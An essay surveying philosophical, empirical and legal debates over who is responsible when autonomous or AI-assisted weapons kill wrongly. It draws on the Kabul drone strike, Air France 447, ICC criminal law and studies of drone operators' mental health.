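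Simpson and Müller think this is plainly the wrong verdict on child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Using weapons requires technical and moral competence, and it is negligent to give them to someone who lacks it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. The same goes for a commander who sends out a nearly autonomous machine. Simpson and Müller therefore deny Sparrow's premise about the commander and hold that the machine's limited autonomy does not excuse her at all.

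They seem right about Kony, and probably about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. But their reply relies on negligence, which makes responsibility easy to assign. If arming a machine that lacks moral competence is always negligent, nobody should ever do it, and Sparrow gets his ban for a different reason. If it is sometimes not negligent, we still need to know who, if anyone, is responsible for a wrongful killing in those cases.

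For less autonomous weapons, whose goals people have fixed in advance, Simpson and Müller draw an analogy with engineering. Suppose engineers build a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible, and perhaps also the inspector who approved it. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind that comes once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being at fault, because building for that flood would have used up money that could do more good elsewhere.

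Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system ought to be. Someone is to blame if the system fails in conditions it was supposed to withstand, but nobody is if it fails in conditions beyond those. For some products, we can only judge whether they are reliable enough by looking at many cases together. Suppose it is permissible for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, and a patient named Andy hallucinates after taking it. This does not show that the drug is worse than it should be, because Andy may be that one patient. The company is still responsible for selling a drug that it knows can do harm, and may owe Andy compensation, but it is not to blame.

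The harvester case looks much the same. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for the farmer's death, but they deny that this makes it wrong to use the weapon. They therefore reject Sparrow's first premise, at least if "responsible" means "blameworthy". The farmer had a right not to be killed, and the weapon's users did not respect it. But they may have *infringed* the right without *violating* it. The philosopher Judith Thomson drew this distinction, on which infringing a right violates it only if the act is wrong. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right, but may be acting permissibly.

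It is less obvious why the farmer should have to bear the risk. He never agreed to it, and the main beneficiaries are the enemy soldiers who no longer have to fight in person. Simpson and Müller consider this problem using figures based on those of the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we expect 40 of them to die.

| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
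|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 million people at 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 19 million at 1 in 19 million, 1 million at 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | 10 million at zero, 10 million at 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 expected deaths saves more lives than the one with 20, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of everyone else. Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable. They think autonomous weapons could instead resemble the last policy, with the army's own soldiers moving into the group with no risk, the enemy's civilians facing less risk than before, and nobody worse off. They therefore require that civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

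These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose the weapon halves the risk for most civilians in a province but doubles it for farmers, because it mistakes their harvesters for tanks. Fewer civilians may die overall, but the farmers are in the position of the sacrificed million, so using the weapon would be impermissible by Simpson and Müller's own reasoning. Or suppose the weapon halves the risk in each strike, but an army that no longer fears losing soldiers launches three times as many strikes. Civilians then face one and a half times the old risk. And if the war is unjust, the farmer can reasonably object to being invaded at all, even though he may have reason to prefer a careful invader.

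Where a weapon does meet the conditions, this reply covers the hard cases directly. It explains the gap away, as Oimann complains, but that seems to be the right result if everybody took due care. There is a gap only if someone *ought* to be responsible, and it is hard to see why anyone ought to be blamed for a death that no reasonable person would have prevented. The same problem can arise with human soldiers. If a soldier with an undiagnosed brain tumour suddenly shoots a prisoner, there may be nobody to blame, and we do not conclude that armies must not use soldiers. Patrick Taylor Smith makes the more general point that human forces routinely cause deaths for which nobody is accountable.

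Much of what Sparrow wanted is also still possible. The farmer's family can demand to know who approved the weapon and why, and the state can owe them compensation, as the drug company may owe Andy. They cannot demand that someone go to prison, but Sparrow himself thinks it would be unjust to punish an officer for something she could not control.

### How much control does a commander need?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that the commander did not control what the weapon did. He argues that a commander can still control the outcome in the sense that matters for responsibility. Oimann places him among several philosophers who look within the military hierarchy for someone responsible.

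The idea has some force, because Sparrow seems to ask for more control than commanders have ever had. A commander's orders do not determine what a human soldier does either. She decides whether, where and when to send him, and with what instructions, and she decides much the same things about an autonomous weapon. In our example, the farmer would have lived if the commander had kept the weapon on the ground, and he might have lived if she had chosen noon instead of dusk.

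A wrongful killing that nobody could predict in a single attack may be predictable over a whole campaign. Suppose the weapon wrongly kills a civilian in one attack out of every thousand. Before any single attack, the commander can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong. But over 3,000 attacks the chance of at least one such killing is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, if the errors are independent. The general who approves the weapon for the whole campaign knows that it will probably kill a civilian wrongly, even if he doesn't know which one, and he can be asked why he accepted that.

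If nobody knows the error rate, because the weapon keeps learning or has never operated in such a place, that ignorance seems more likely to count against the people who use it than to excuse them, although Matthias would say it excuses them. Like the operator who trusted a score of 87%, they need to show that the risk was worth taking, which is difficult if they don't know how large it is. Unless they had no reasonable alternative, they were probably reckless, and responsibility is easy to assign. The remaining hard cases are fewer than Matthias suggests. In these, people either knew the risk and reasonably accepted it or were misled by good evidence about it.

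Oimann questions placing so much responsibility on the commander. A commander trains her human soldiers, but other people shape most of what the weapon does. She may have no way to know how the weapon will behave in a messy environment, so we might be holding her responsible merely because of her rank. This is a good objection to blaming her in the harvester case. She had some control, but responsibility also requires knowledge, and she had no reason to expect a harvester.

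Himmelreich's reply therefore only partly covers the hard cases. Under it, someone must explain the decision to launch, and we can blame her if the explanation is bad. If the explanation is good, she is not to blame, even though she had control.

### Accepting the blame in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard agree with Sparrow that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do. In a 2022 paper they propose that armies may use one only if some person, fully aware of this, freely accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever it does. They call this a "moral gambit". Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, had earlier suggested a similar "blank check" from a person of sufficiently high standing. On both proposals, it is fair to hold a human responsible for what the machine chose if she agreed to it, so Sparrow is wrong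 that it must be unfair.

But Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. With a weapon meant to kill people, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives, and they think nobody may do that, however willing she is to take the blame. Their position on lethal weapons is therefore close to Sparrow's, and the gambit does not apply to the commander who sent the weapon after tanks with people inside. It might apply to a weapon designed to stop boats by fouling their propellers that unexpectedly drowns a fisherman.

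Even in the fisherman's case, accepting responsibility probably does not make anyone blameworthy. Suppose an officer promises to take the blame if it rains tomorrow. If it rains, perhaps she should keep her promise and apologise to everyone, but the rain is not her fault. The officer who launched the boat-stopping weapon did do something that led to the death, but whether she was at fault depends on whether launching it was a reasonable risk, not on her promise. Oimann similarly criticises the gambit and no-fault liability schemes for settling who will make amends without identifying anyone who is culpable.

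In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) objects that the gambit would fail in real armies. He imagines Jay, a senior officer who takes the gambit and loses. Chomanski expects that Jay would face no consequences, which would make his responsibility mostly nominal. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other people, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, later called it a tragic mistake, and punished nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American military justice let commanders decide whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might call their own judgement into question.

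If armies did enforce the gambit, Chomanski thinks they would have the opposite problem. Kay, another of his imaginary officers, has a weapon that would probably save innocent lives, but an ethics audit of it is still under way. She waits, because she will be blamed for acting hastily if she uses it and something goes wrong, but nobody will blame her if people die while she waits.

He compares her with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1980s a team there was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski finds some evidence of the same fear among soldiers. Two international lawyers, writing twenty years after the massacre at Srebrenica, complained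 that United Nations peacekeepers still feared penalties for acting more than for doing nothing.

Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that they were writing about moral responsibility, which does not depend on whether an army enforces it. Jay may be guilty even if his superiors protect him. Chomanski partly accepts this, since he says that Jay might blame himself and outsiders might blame him. But Taddeo and Blanchard also recommend audits and procedures for redress, which are meant for real institutions, so it is fair to ask how those institutions behave.

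We could avoid excessive caution by judging Kay on whether her decision was reasonable when she made it, and by holding her to account for unreasonable delay as well. That would be sensible, but it undermines the gambit, because if we do not blame officers who took a reasonable risk and were unlucky, nobody is to blame in hard cases after all. Chomanski wants more research on how any such scheme would balance using weapons too readily against using them too rarely, but he does not conclude that we should give up the gambit.

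### What people say about Sparrow's case

Sparrow says that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. This is a claim about what people think, so it can be tested. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

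All participants read a version of the surrender story, in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory and its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In each participant's version, chosen at random, the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were each responsible for the deaths. Kneer and Christen asked about causal and moral responsibility separately, to discourage participants from confusing the two.

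Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether an AI or a human pilot carried it out. They held the AI less morally responsible than the pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they did not seem to find the idea of a responsible machine absurd, since the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall, and in the United States and Germany separately. In Japan it was not clearly different from the midpoint.

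Some of the responsibility seemed to move to the general. In all three countries participants held him more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. Americans and Germans clearly held him responsible only if he had sent the AI, while Japanese participants held him responsible either way. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human pair and the pair with a machine. (That does not prove the totals were equal, since a study of this size could miss a small difference.)

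Kneer and Christen connect their results to an argument by John Danaher. He has argued that people want to punish somebody when a wrong is done, and that robots will leave this desire without a suitable target, which he calls a "retribution gap". The ratings fit his idea, but Kneer and Christen did not ask whether anyone should be punished, and someone can hold a machine responsible without wanting to punish it. They report that a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues found that people in charge escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person.

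The experiment is good evidence against Sparrow's claim about how people react, but it does not establish whether the general deserves blame. The ratings are consistent with participants having correctly seen that he was responsible, as someone who denies the gap can say, or with their having wanted a culprit and settled on an innocent man, as someone who believes in the gap can say. Hardly any philosophers think that current machines can be morally responsible, so most would say that participants were mistaken about EMEX2.

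Kneer and Christen also do not mention telling participants whether Smith had good reason to trust the system. Participants who assumed that he had been careless were judging an easy case, so we can learn little from the results about hard ones. The findings come from a single story and from three rich democracies. They are perhaps most useful as a warning. A manufacturer or an army has an incentive to encourage people to blame a machine if they readily do so, and people may pick the wrong human culprit if they look harder for one when a machine has killed. Nobody in the story was watching the aircraft and able to stop it, so we do not know how much of the blame participants would have given to an operator.

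## How is responsibility divided among operator, commander, developer and state?

Participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment could blame only a general and a pilot. Real drone strikes involve many more people, which can leave no one clearly responsible even when no machine makes any of the decisions. This seems to have happened in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when an American drone killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine others. As far as the official findings show, people made every decision in that attack.

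### The Kabul strike

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On the morning of the 29th, a surveillance team saw a white Corolla stop at a building they were watching and followed it for about eight hours. Ahmadi was driving it around the city for his job with an American charity. In the late afternoon he pulled into the courtyard of his home, and the strike cell, the team running the attack, hit the car with a Hellfire missile.

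Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, investigated the strike and presented his findings on 3 November 2021, though his full report is classified. He said the team had followed the wrong Corolla and never found the right one. Because they already believed the driver was a bomber, they read innocent events as confirmation and took a computer bag as a sign of explosives. People involved in the strike also failed to share what they knew. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer would notice the child only by looking for one. He found mistakes in how the team carried out the strike, but no violation of the law of war, and he called the strike an honest mistake.

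General Said left discipline to the chain of command. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, had already said publicly that he was fully responsible for the strike. He and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, reviewed the findings, and neither recommended punishing anyone. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted this in December. His spokesman blamed a breakdown in process, not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

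### Many hands

When many people contribute in different ways to what an organisation does, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the "problem of many hands". In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he thinks we often give up too early on identifying who is responsible because we accept bad excuses.

One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In a large organisation this is often true, since the next person on shift could have fired the missile. But if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same.

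Ignorance is often a weak excuse as well. A senior official can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Although nobody could have predicted that the strike cell would misread a computer bag, the commanders could have foreseen that people told to stop a second bombing, three days after the first, would be too ready to see bombs, and they could have prepared for that.

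Even so, Thompson thinks blaming individuals has a limit. We might blame everyone who made a mistake as much as they deserve, and the total could still seem far too small for the harm. In Kabul, an analyst misjudged a bag, somebody failed to pass something on, and ten people died. Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a "responsibility void", nobody is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is "fragmented", at least some of the people responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. Kabul looks more like fragmentation, though we would need the classified report to be sure.

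Having several people check a target should make a strike safer if they check independently. Suppose three people check each target and each misses one mistake in ten. If they work independently, only one mistake in a thousand gets past all three. If the second and third simply trust the first, one in ten gets through, and each of those two can truthfully say that she relied on a colleague. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of American strikes, which fits this pattern. In Bo's account of it, the person who estimates casualties may feel that the commander pushed for a low number, while the commander believes that he acted on good information.

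Said recommended putting someone on the strike team to question its conclusions, which would restore some of that independence. Thompson would go further and make named people responsible for the design of the organisation itself. They would monitor how it works and correct its faults, and if they neglected this, we would know whom to blame for the next disaster. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for describing what went wrong in the American government without judging any individual. The Pentagon's conclusion about Kabul is open to the same criticism, because if the process broke down, somebody designed it or had the authority to fix it.

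### Joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) answers the problem of many hands differently, arguing that a drone strike is a "joint action". Two or more people act jointly if they share an end that each has only because the others have it too, and each intentionally does their own part, correctly believing that together they will achieve that end.

In his main example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb beside a road. A drone sends close-up video to its crew, analysts correctly judge that the man is laying a bomb, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The analysts contribute by finding something out and the operator by using force. Neither contribution makes sense alone, because the operator would not fire without the analysts' judgement, and they would not send it to her unless they expected her to act on it. All of them want the man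 killed if and only if they know that he is laying a bomb.

Miller concludes that each person is individually responsible for their own contribution, so the analysts must answer for the identification and the operator for the shot. He also concludes that each is responsible, jointly with the others, for the man's death. This joint responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided among them. If two people push a man off a cliff, each is guilty of murder, and likewise adding a fifth person to a crew of four does not make the others less responsible.

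That does not make everyone equally blameworthy, and the crew in Miller's example deserve praise. When a joint act goes badly wrong, he thinks that commanders should usually be punished more heavily than their subordinates and that the institution might be criminally liable. The operator may have diminished responsibility because she acts under orders, but she still pulls the trigger freely and should refuse if the strike would be unlawful.

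Miller's theory works best when the crew succeed. In Kabul the team presumably wanted to kill the driver if and only if he was a bomber, and they failed. But they attacked the car jointly, knowing that such attacks sometimes kill the wrong people, so it seems fair to ask all of them to answer for the deaths. The theory mainly rules out the reply "I only did my part". It does not settle whether any of them is to blame, which depends on how carefully each one acted.

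It is harder to explain how the developer shares responsibility. Miller says that designers and manufacturers share responsibility if they knew how unpredictable a weapon was. But someone who trained an image classifier three years ago has never heard of the operator or the man by the road, so it is hard to argue that she and the operator acted together. It seems simpler to hold the developer responsible for her own conduct, such as leaving bad test results out of the manual.

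If software replaces the analysts, it can pass a target to the operator, but Miller denies that it can share the crew's goal or recognise a moral reason, so on his view it takes on none of the responsibility. The people who rely on it, and those who decided that they should, are still responsible. Whether he would accept a particular weapon depends on what people can still do after it has picked a target.

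| Weapon | What people can do in time | Miller's view |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each attack | Check the target and decide whether to fire | Permissible in principle, and preferable wherever it works |
| Supervised, with enough time | Judge each target and override the weapon | Can be permissible |
| Supervised, against many attackers at once, such as a squadron attacking a warship with no civilians nearby | Stop the whole defence, but not judge each aircraft | Can be permissible, depending on the stakes |
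| Supervised, against one urgent threat, such as a suicide pilot carrying a huge bomb towards a city | Press stop, but without time for an informed judgement | A sharper dilemma, but sometimes permissible |
| Nobody can intervene | Nothing | Prohibit |

He accepts some supervised weapons because they may defend people whom a slower, human-controlled weapon could not. Commanders who decide to use one are jointly responsible for the results, and an operator who could and should have stopped it is responsible for failing to do so. He also requires that shutting the weapon down leave its users no worse off than if they had never switched it on.

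Miller would prohibit weapons with nobody in or on the loop because only human beings can understand moral principles and act on them. An enemy can jam the link between operator and weapon, which is an obvious military reason, given by Sparrow, to design a weapon that its operator cannot override. Miller, however, finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design one.

His prohibition also cannot be justified by a lack of responsible people, because he argues that commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the harm if they know or should know the danger, whether or not somebody has a stop button. The operator in the suicide pilot case has a button but no time to use it well, so her moral position is close to that of an operator without one. Safety is a better argument for the prohibition. An operator who sees a weapon attacking the wrong side can stop the attack,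 even if she could not have judged each target. This is a good reason to want a button, but only where somebody can see what the weapon is doing and reach it in time.

### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident with an automated system, the public and the press often blame the person closest to the controls. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system may instead protect the machine's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failures.

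One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who also lost the software protection that normally prevents dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up, when an aircraft that is losing lift needs its nose down. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and they lose lift at about 10, but the angle eventually reached 41 degrees.

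The design of the aircraft made things worse. At an angle of 41 degrees, the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The control sticks also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

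French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of watching a screen.

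She does not claim that the pilots were blameless, since they had enough information to recover and an experienced pilot should know what to do in a stall. She objects that responsibility for flying has stayed with the pilot while much of the control has moved to software and its designers. She also accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and by the time the press reported on it, investigators had traced the fault to its software. A few well-known accidents cannot show how common crumple zones are, and her main cases are civilian. In Kabul the army did not put the blame on its operators. Armed forces may have more reason than airlines to protect their operators, since punishing one draws attention to the officers who gave the orders.

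### When is "the system did it" an evasion?

It is unfair to blame an operator for a mistake she could not have noticed or could not have done anything about. Suppose that software labels a van as hostile and will fire in two seconds unless she presses stop, and that she has no other information about the van. If the driver turns out to be a civilian, she can fairly say that the system did it, although this leaves out the people who built and deployed the system. That excuse would not be fair if she had two minutes of clear video and spent them looking at her phone.

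The same words mean something different when they come from the officer who gave her two seconds. He may know nothing about the plumber, but he chose the time limit and decided that the weapon would fire by default. The developer who set the threshold for a hostile label is in a similar position. A source in +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Israel's armed forces describe a more careful process. If the source is right, he may bear some blame for accepting such a short check, but most of the blame belongs to whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

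Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. He worries that leaders will use artificial intelligence as a "moral car wash", putting so many scores and procedures between themselves and a killing that it feels technically authorised rather than like something they did. Responsibility would then fall on operators at the bottom of the hierarchy who could not really intervene. He compares a commander with a ship's captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another. The navy still relieves her of command, because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her.

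Filler is right that armies choose many of the conditions that make responsibility hard to assign. They decide whether to record why an analyst approved a target, how many strikes an operator must review in an hour, and whether anyone has the job of investigating afterwards. But his claim seems too strong for cases like the farmer in the combine harvester, where everyone took due care. Perhaps someone should still answer for the farmer's death, as the captain does for the collision. Losing a command is a sensible penalty for that purpose because a navy can impose it without proving that the captain deserves prison, but nobody in the Kabul case received even that penalty.

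### What a criminal court would need to prove

Criminal liability requires more than a bad decision. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In a 2008 decision on two Congolese militia leaders, the court's judges read this as requiring direct intent, which means that the attacker must intend to attack civilians. An operator who fires at a van because she sincerely believes that the driver is a combatant lacks that intent. Under the Statute, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required mental state. The belief does not have to be reasonable, although it will be hard to prove that an absurd belief was sincere.

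Relying on a machine makes such mistakes easier to make. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes how autonomous weapons, and people who rely on algorithms, can cause harm that looks like a war crime from the outside even though no human had the guilty mind that the crime requires.

Whether a court could convict the operator for taking a risk depends on the law it applies. She is reckless if she knows that the driver may well be a civilian and takes an unjustified risk. Many European legal systems have a similar idea, *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who foresees a harm as possible and accepts it. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, under a rule that refers to "wilful" attacks. The Rome Statute,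 however, requires a person either to mean to cause a result or to know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, unless another provision says otherwise. An operator who approves a strike at a score of 87% is far from knowing that she will kill a civilian.

Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), examines what mental state a court would have to establish in someone who attacks with a semi-autonomous weapon or with AI support. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of her work, accepting a lower standard such as *dolus eventualis* would help only in specific circumstances. Most cases where people and machines work together would not meet even that standard, partly because automation changes the conditions in which people think. An operator who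 has learned to trust a system may never consider that this target could be a civilian, in which case she has not consciously accepted the risk.

Lowering the standard could also make convictions less fair. The operator sees the score and presses the key, so she is the easiest person to convict of taking a known risk. Those who chose the software and the time limit are further from the act. Bo asks whether courts will misplace responsibility on operators in this way. Nobody knows yet, and when Bo wrote in May 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

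Prosecutors will probably pay more attention to omissions as operators become supervisors. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack a tank that instead targets a bus full of civilians. If the operator sees the bus, has time to stop the weapon and lets it continue because she wants the passengers dead, she seems as guilty as if she had fired. But the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, and the case against her is much weaker if she froze or assumed that the weapon's choice of target was right.

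Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that an attack with an autonomous weapon is always the act of the person who uses it, even if a failure makes the weapon hit something that person never intended to hit. On this view, a defence lawyer could not succeed by arguing that the weapon attacked the bus and the operator did nothing. This would make the attack the user's act, but a court would still have to establish intent.

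Developers are even less likely to face a war crimes court. Gaeta notes that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, while programmers usually work in peacetime and have no link to a particular war. A 1977 treaty requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta suggests that if this duty also bound the individuals involved, a serious breach might make them criminally responsible, though she says the idea needs more work. Bo is more willing to hold programmers responsible, because they keep some control over how the weapon behaves after they hand it over. On her view, they could be liable if they were able to foresee that its behaviour might result in a crime.

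### Commanders and orders

A commander who orders an attack on people she knows to be civilians is guilty in her own right. Command responsibility applies instead when her subordinates commit crimes and she fails to act. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if she had effective control over her forces, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

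A commander can be liable for a crime she "should have known" about, which is a much lower standard than intent. But a prosecutor must first prove that somebody under her command committed that crime intentionally. If the operator made an honest mistake, the operator committed no crime, so the officer who gave the operator two seconds had none to prevent. The weapon can't have committed one either, because it is not a subordinate and has no intentions.

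Operators who knew they were attacking civilians might plead that they were obeying orders. The Rome Statute allows this as a defence to a war crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The defence fails for the operator who has read the plumber's name on the van and fires because her commander insists. An order to kill someone they both know is a civilian is manifestly unlawful. If the commander had told her only to approve every target above 85%, the order would be less obviously unlawful. But an operator who sincerely trusted the number probably would not need the defence, because she would have lacked the intent the crime requires.

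### The state

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even if no one is convicted. Gaeta argues that when a state's forces use an autonomous weapon, it is "unquestionable" that the weapon's actions are acts of that state, including attacks the user did not intend. Otherwise, she says, it would be almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the law of war. A state remains responsible when a soldier disobeys instructions, so it would be odd if it could avoid responsibility by showing that a machine malfunctioned.

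But the state is responsible only if the attack also broke a rule. If the forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state can argue that it did nothing unlawful and owes the victims nothing. Said found more or less this about Kabul, at least under the law of war. In October 2021 the Pentagon offered Ahmadi's relatives condolence payments and help to leave Afghanistan. It described the payments as *ex gratia*, meaning that it accepted no legal duty to pay.

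## Do distance and machine assistance weaken the operator's sense of responsibility?

A court or a government can hold people responsible for a killing whether or not they feel responsible. But an operator who feels that she would be responsible for a killing may study the screen more carefully before she fires. Critics of armed drones have long worried that distance weakens this feeling, and psychologists have begun to test whether advice from software weakens it too.

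### Killing without being there

With a tele-operated drone, people still choose the target and fire. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues in *Moral Predators* (2010) that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use such aircraft when it can. He starts from the principle that nobody should order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve a good aim in a way that safer means could not. An officer who makes a soldier defuse a bomb by hand when a working robot is available wrongs that soldier. By the same reasoning, she should not send a pilot over an air-defence battery if a drone would do the job just as well.

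Strawser's principle does not require using drones if their crews would kill more civilians than pilots would, because the pilot's safety would then come at the civilians' expense. So someone could accept his whole argument and still oppose drones if she believed that fighting through a screen makes people careless.

In *The Cubicle Warrior* (2010), Lamber Royakkers and Rinie van Est argue that the system around a remote operator conditions her to dehumanise the enemy, which leaves her morally disengaged from the killing. They expect this to get worse as software tidies up the images she sees, takes over moral choices and speeds up decisions. They conclude that we cannot reasonably hold such an operator responsible, which is a much stronger claim than saying she feels less responsible.

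Physical distance may matter less than what the operator can see. The crew of a high-flying bomber may never see anyone they kill, whereas a drone crew may watch a man for days, see him eat with his family, and later see his body. Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Drones, Information Technology, and Distance* (2013) that good video can restore some of the closeness that remote fighting takes away. This closeness is one-sided because the man cannot see the crew or surrender to them. It also does not guarantee understanding, since the team that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul had watched him for hours and still took him for a bomber.

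In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Paul Kahn argues that soldiers are permitted to kill each other only because each is defending himself against the other, since those on both sides may have done nothing wrong as individuals. A side that runs no risk loses that permission. It is then acting more like a police force, which needs a reason to use force against a particular person. This objection does not depend on what the operator feels or sees.

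Kahn seems to ask too much of the individual soldier. An operator in Nevada may be in no danger, but she can fight in defence of infantry who are. If McMahan is right that a man's liability to be killed depends on what he is responsible for, the operator's own safety does not affect it. Kahn's argument works best against a state whose soldiers and civilians are all beyond the enemy's reach. Even then, it seems to show only that the state needs better evidence about each person it kills from a distance.

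### Drone crews' mental health

In 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators, which troops called the "Nintendo Medal" (Army Times, *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, 2026). The Pentagon soon dropped the medal. If killing through a screen felt like a game, we would expect drone crews to suffer little from it.

The largest study gives this idea some support. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, of whom 2,856 had worked as drone operators. Clinicians had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 3.3% of the drone operators and 6.9% of the others. The operators were younger and had served for less time, but their risk of a new diagnosis was still 34% lower after the researchers adjusted for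 such differences.

That does not show that the operators were detached. The comparison group was the rest of the enlisted army, including soldiers who had faced bombs and gunfire. Army operators mainly do reconnaissance, and many may never have fired anything. They were also 35% less likely to take a screening questionnaire for PTSD, so clinicians may have missed some cases. However, the operators who did take it scored about the same as other soldiers.

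A 2023 review quoted in Army Times found that drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms in general than the crews of crewed aircraft. This finding and the comparison with ground soldiers can both be right if the crews of crewed aircraft have fewer symptoms than ground soldiers.

Even when operators are distressed, killing may not be the cause. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) found no clinical PTSD among 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes. Operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.7 on a depression scale, against 2.6 for newer ones, though a score of up to 8 counts as normal. Gal and colleagues think the difference could reflect burnout over a career more than exposure to combat. The study had only 12 newer operators, all volunteers, and some participants may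 have feared that colleagues would recognise their answers.

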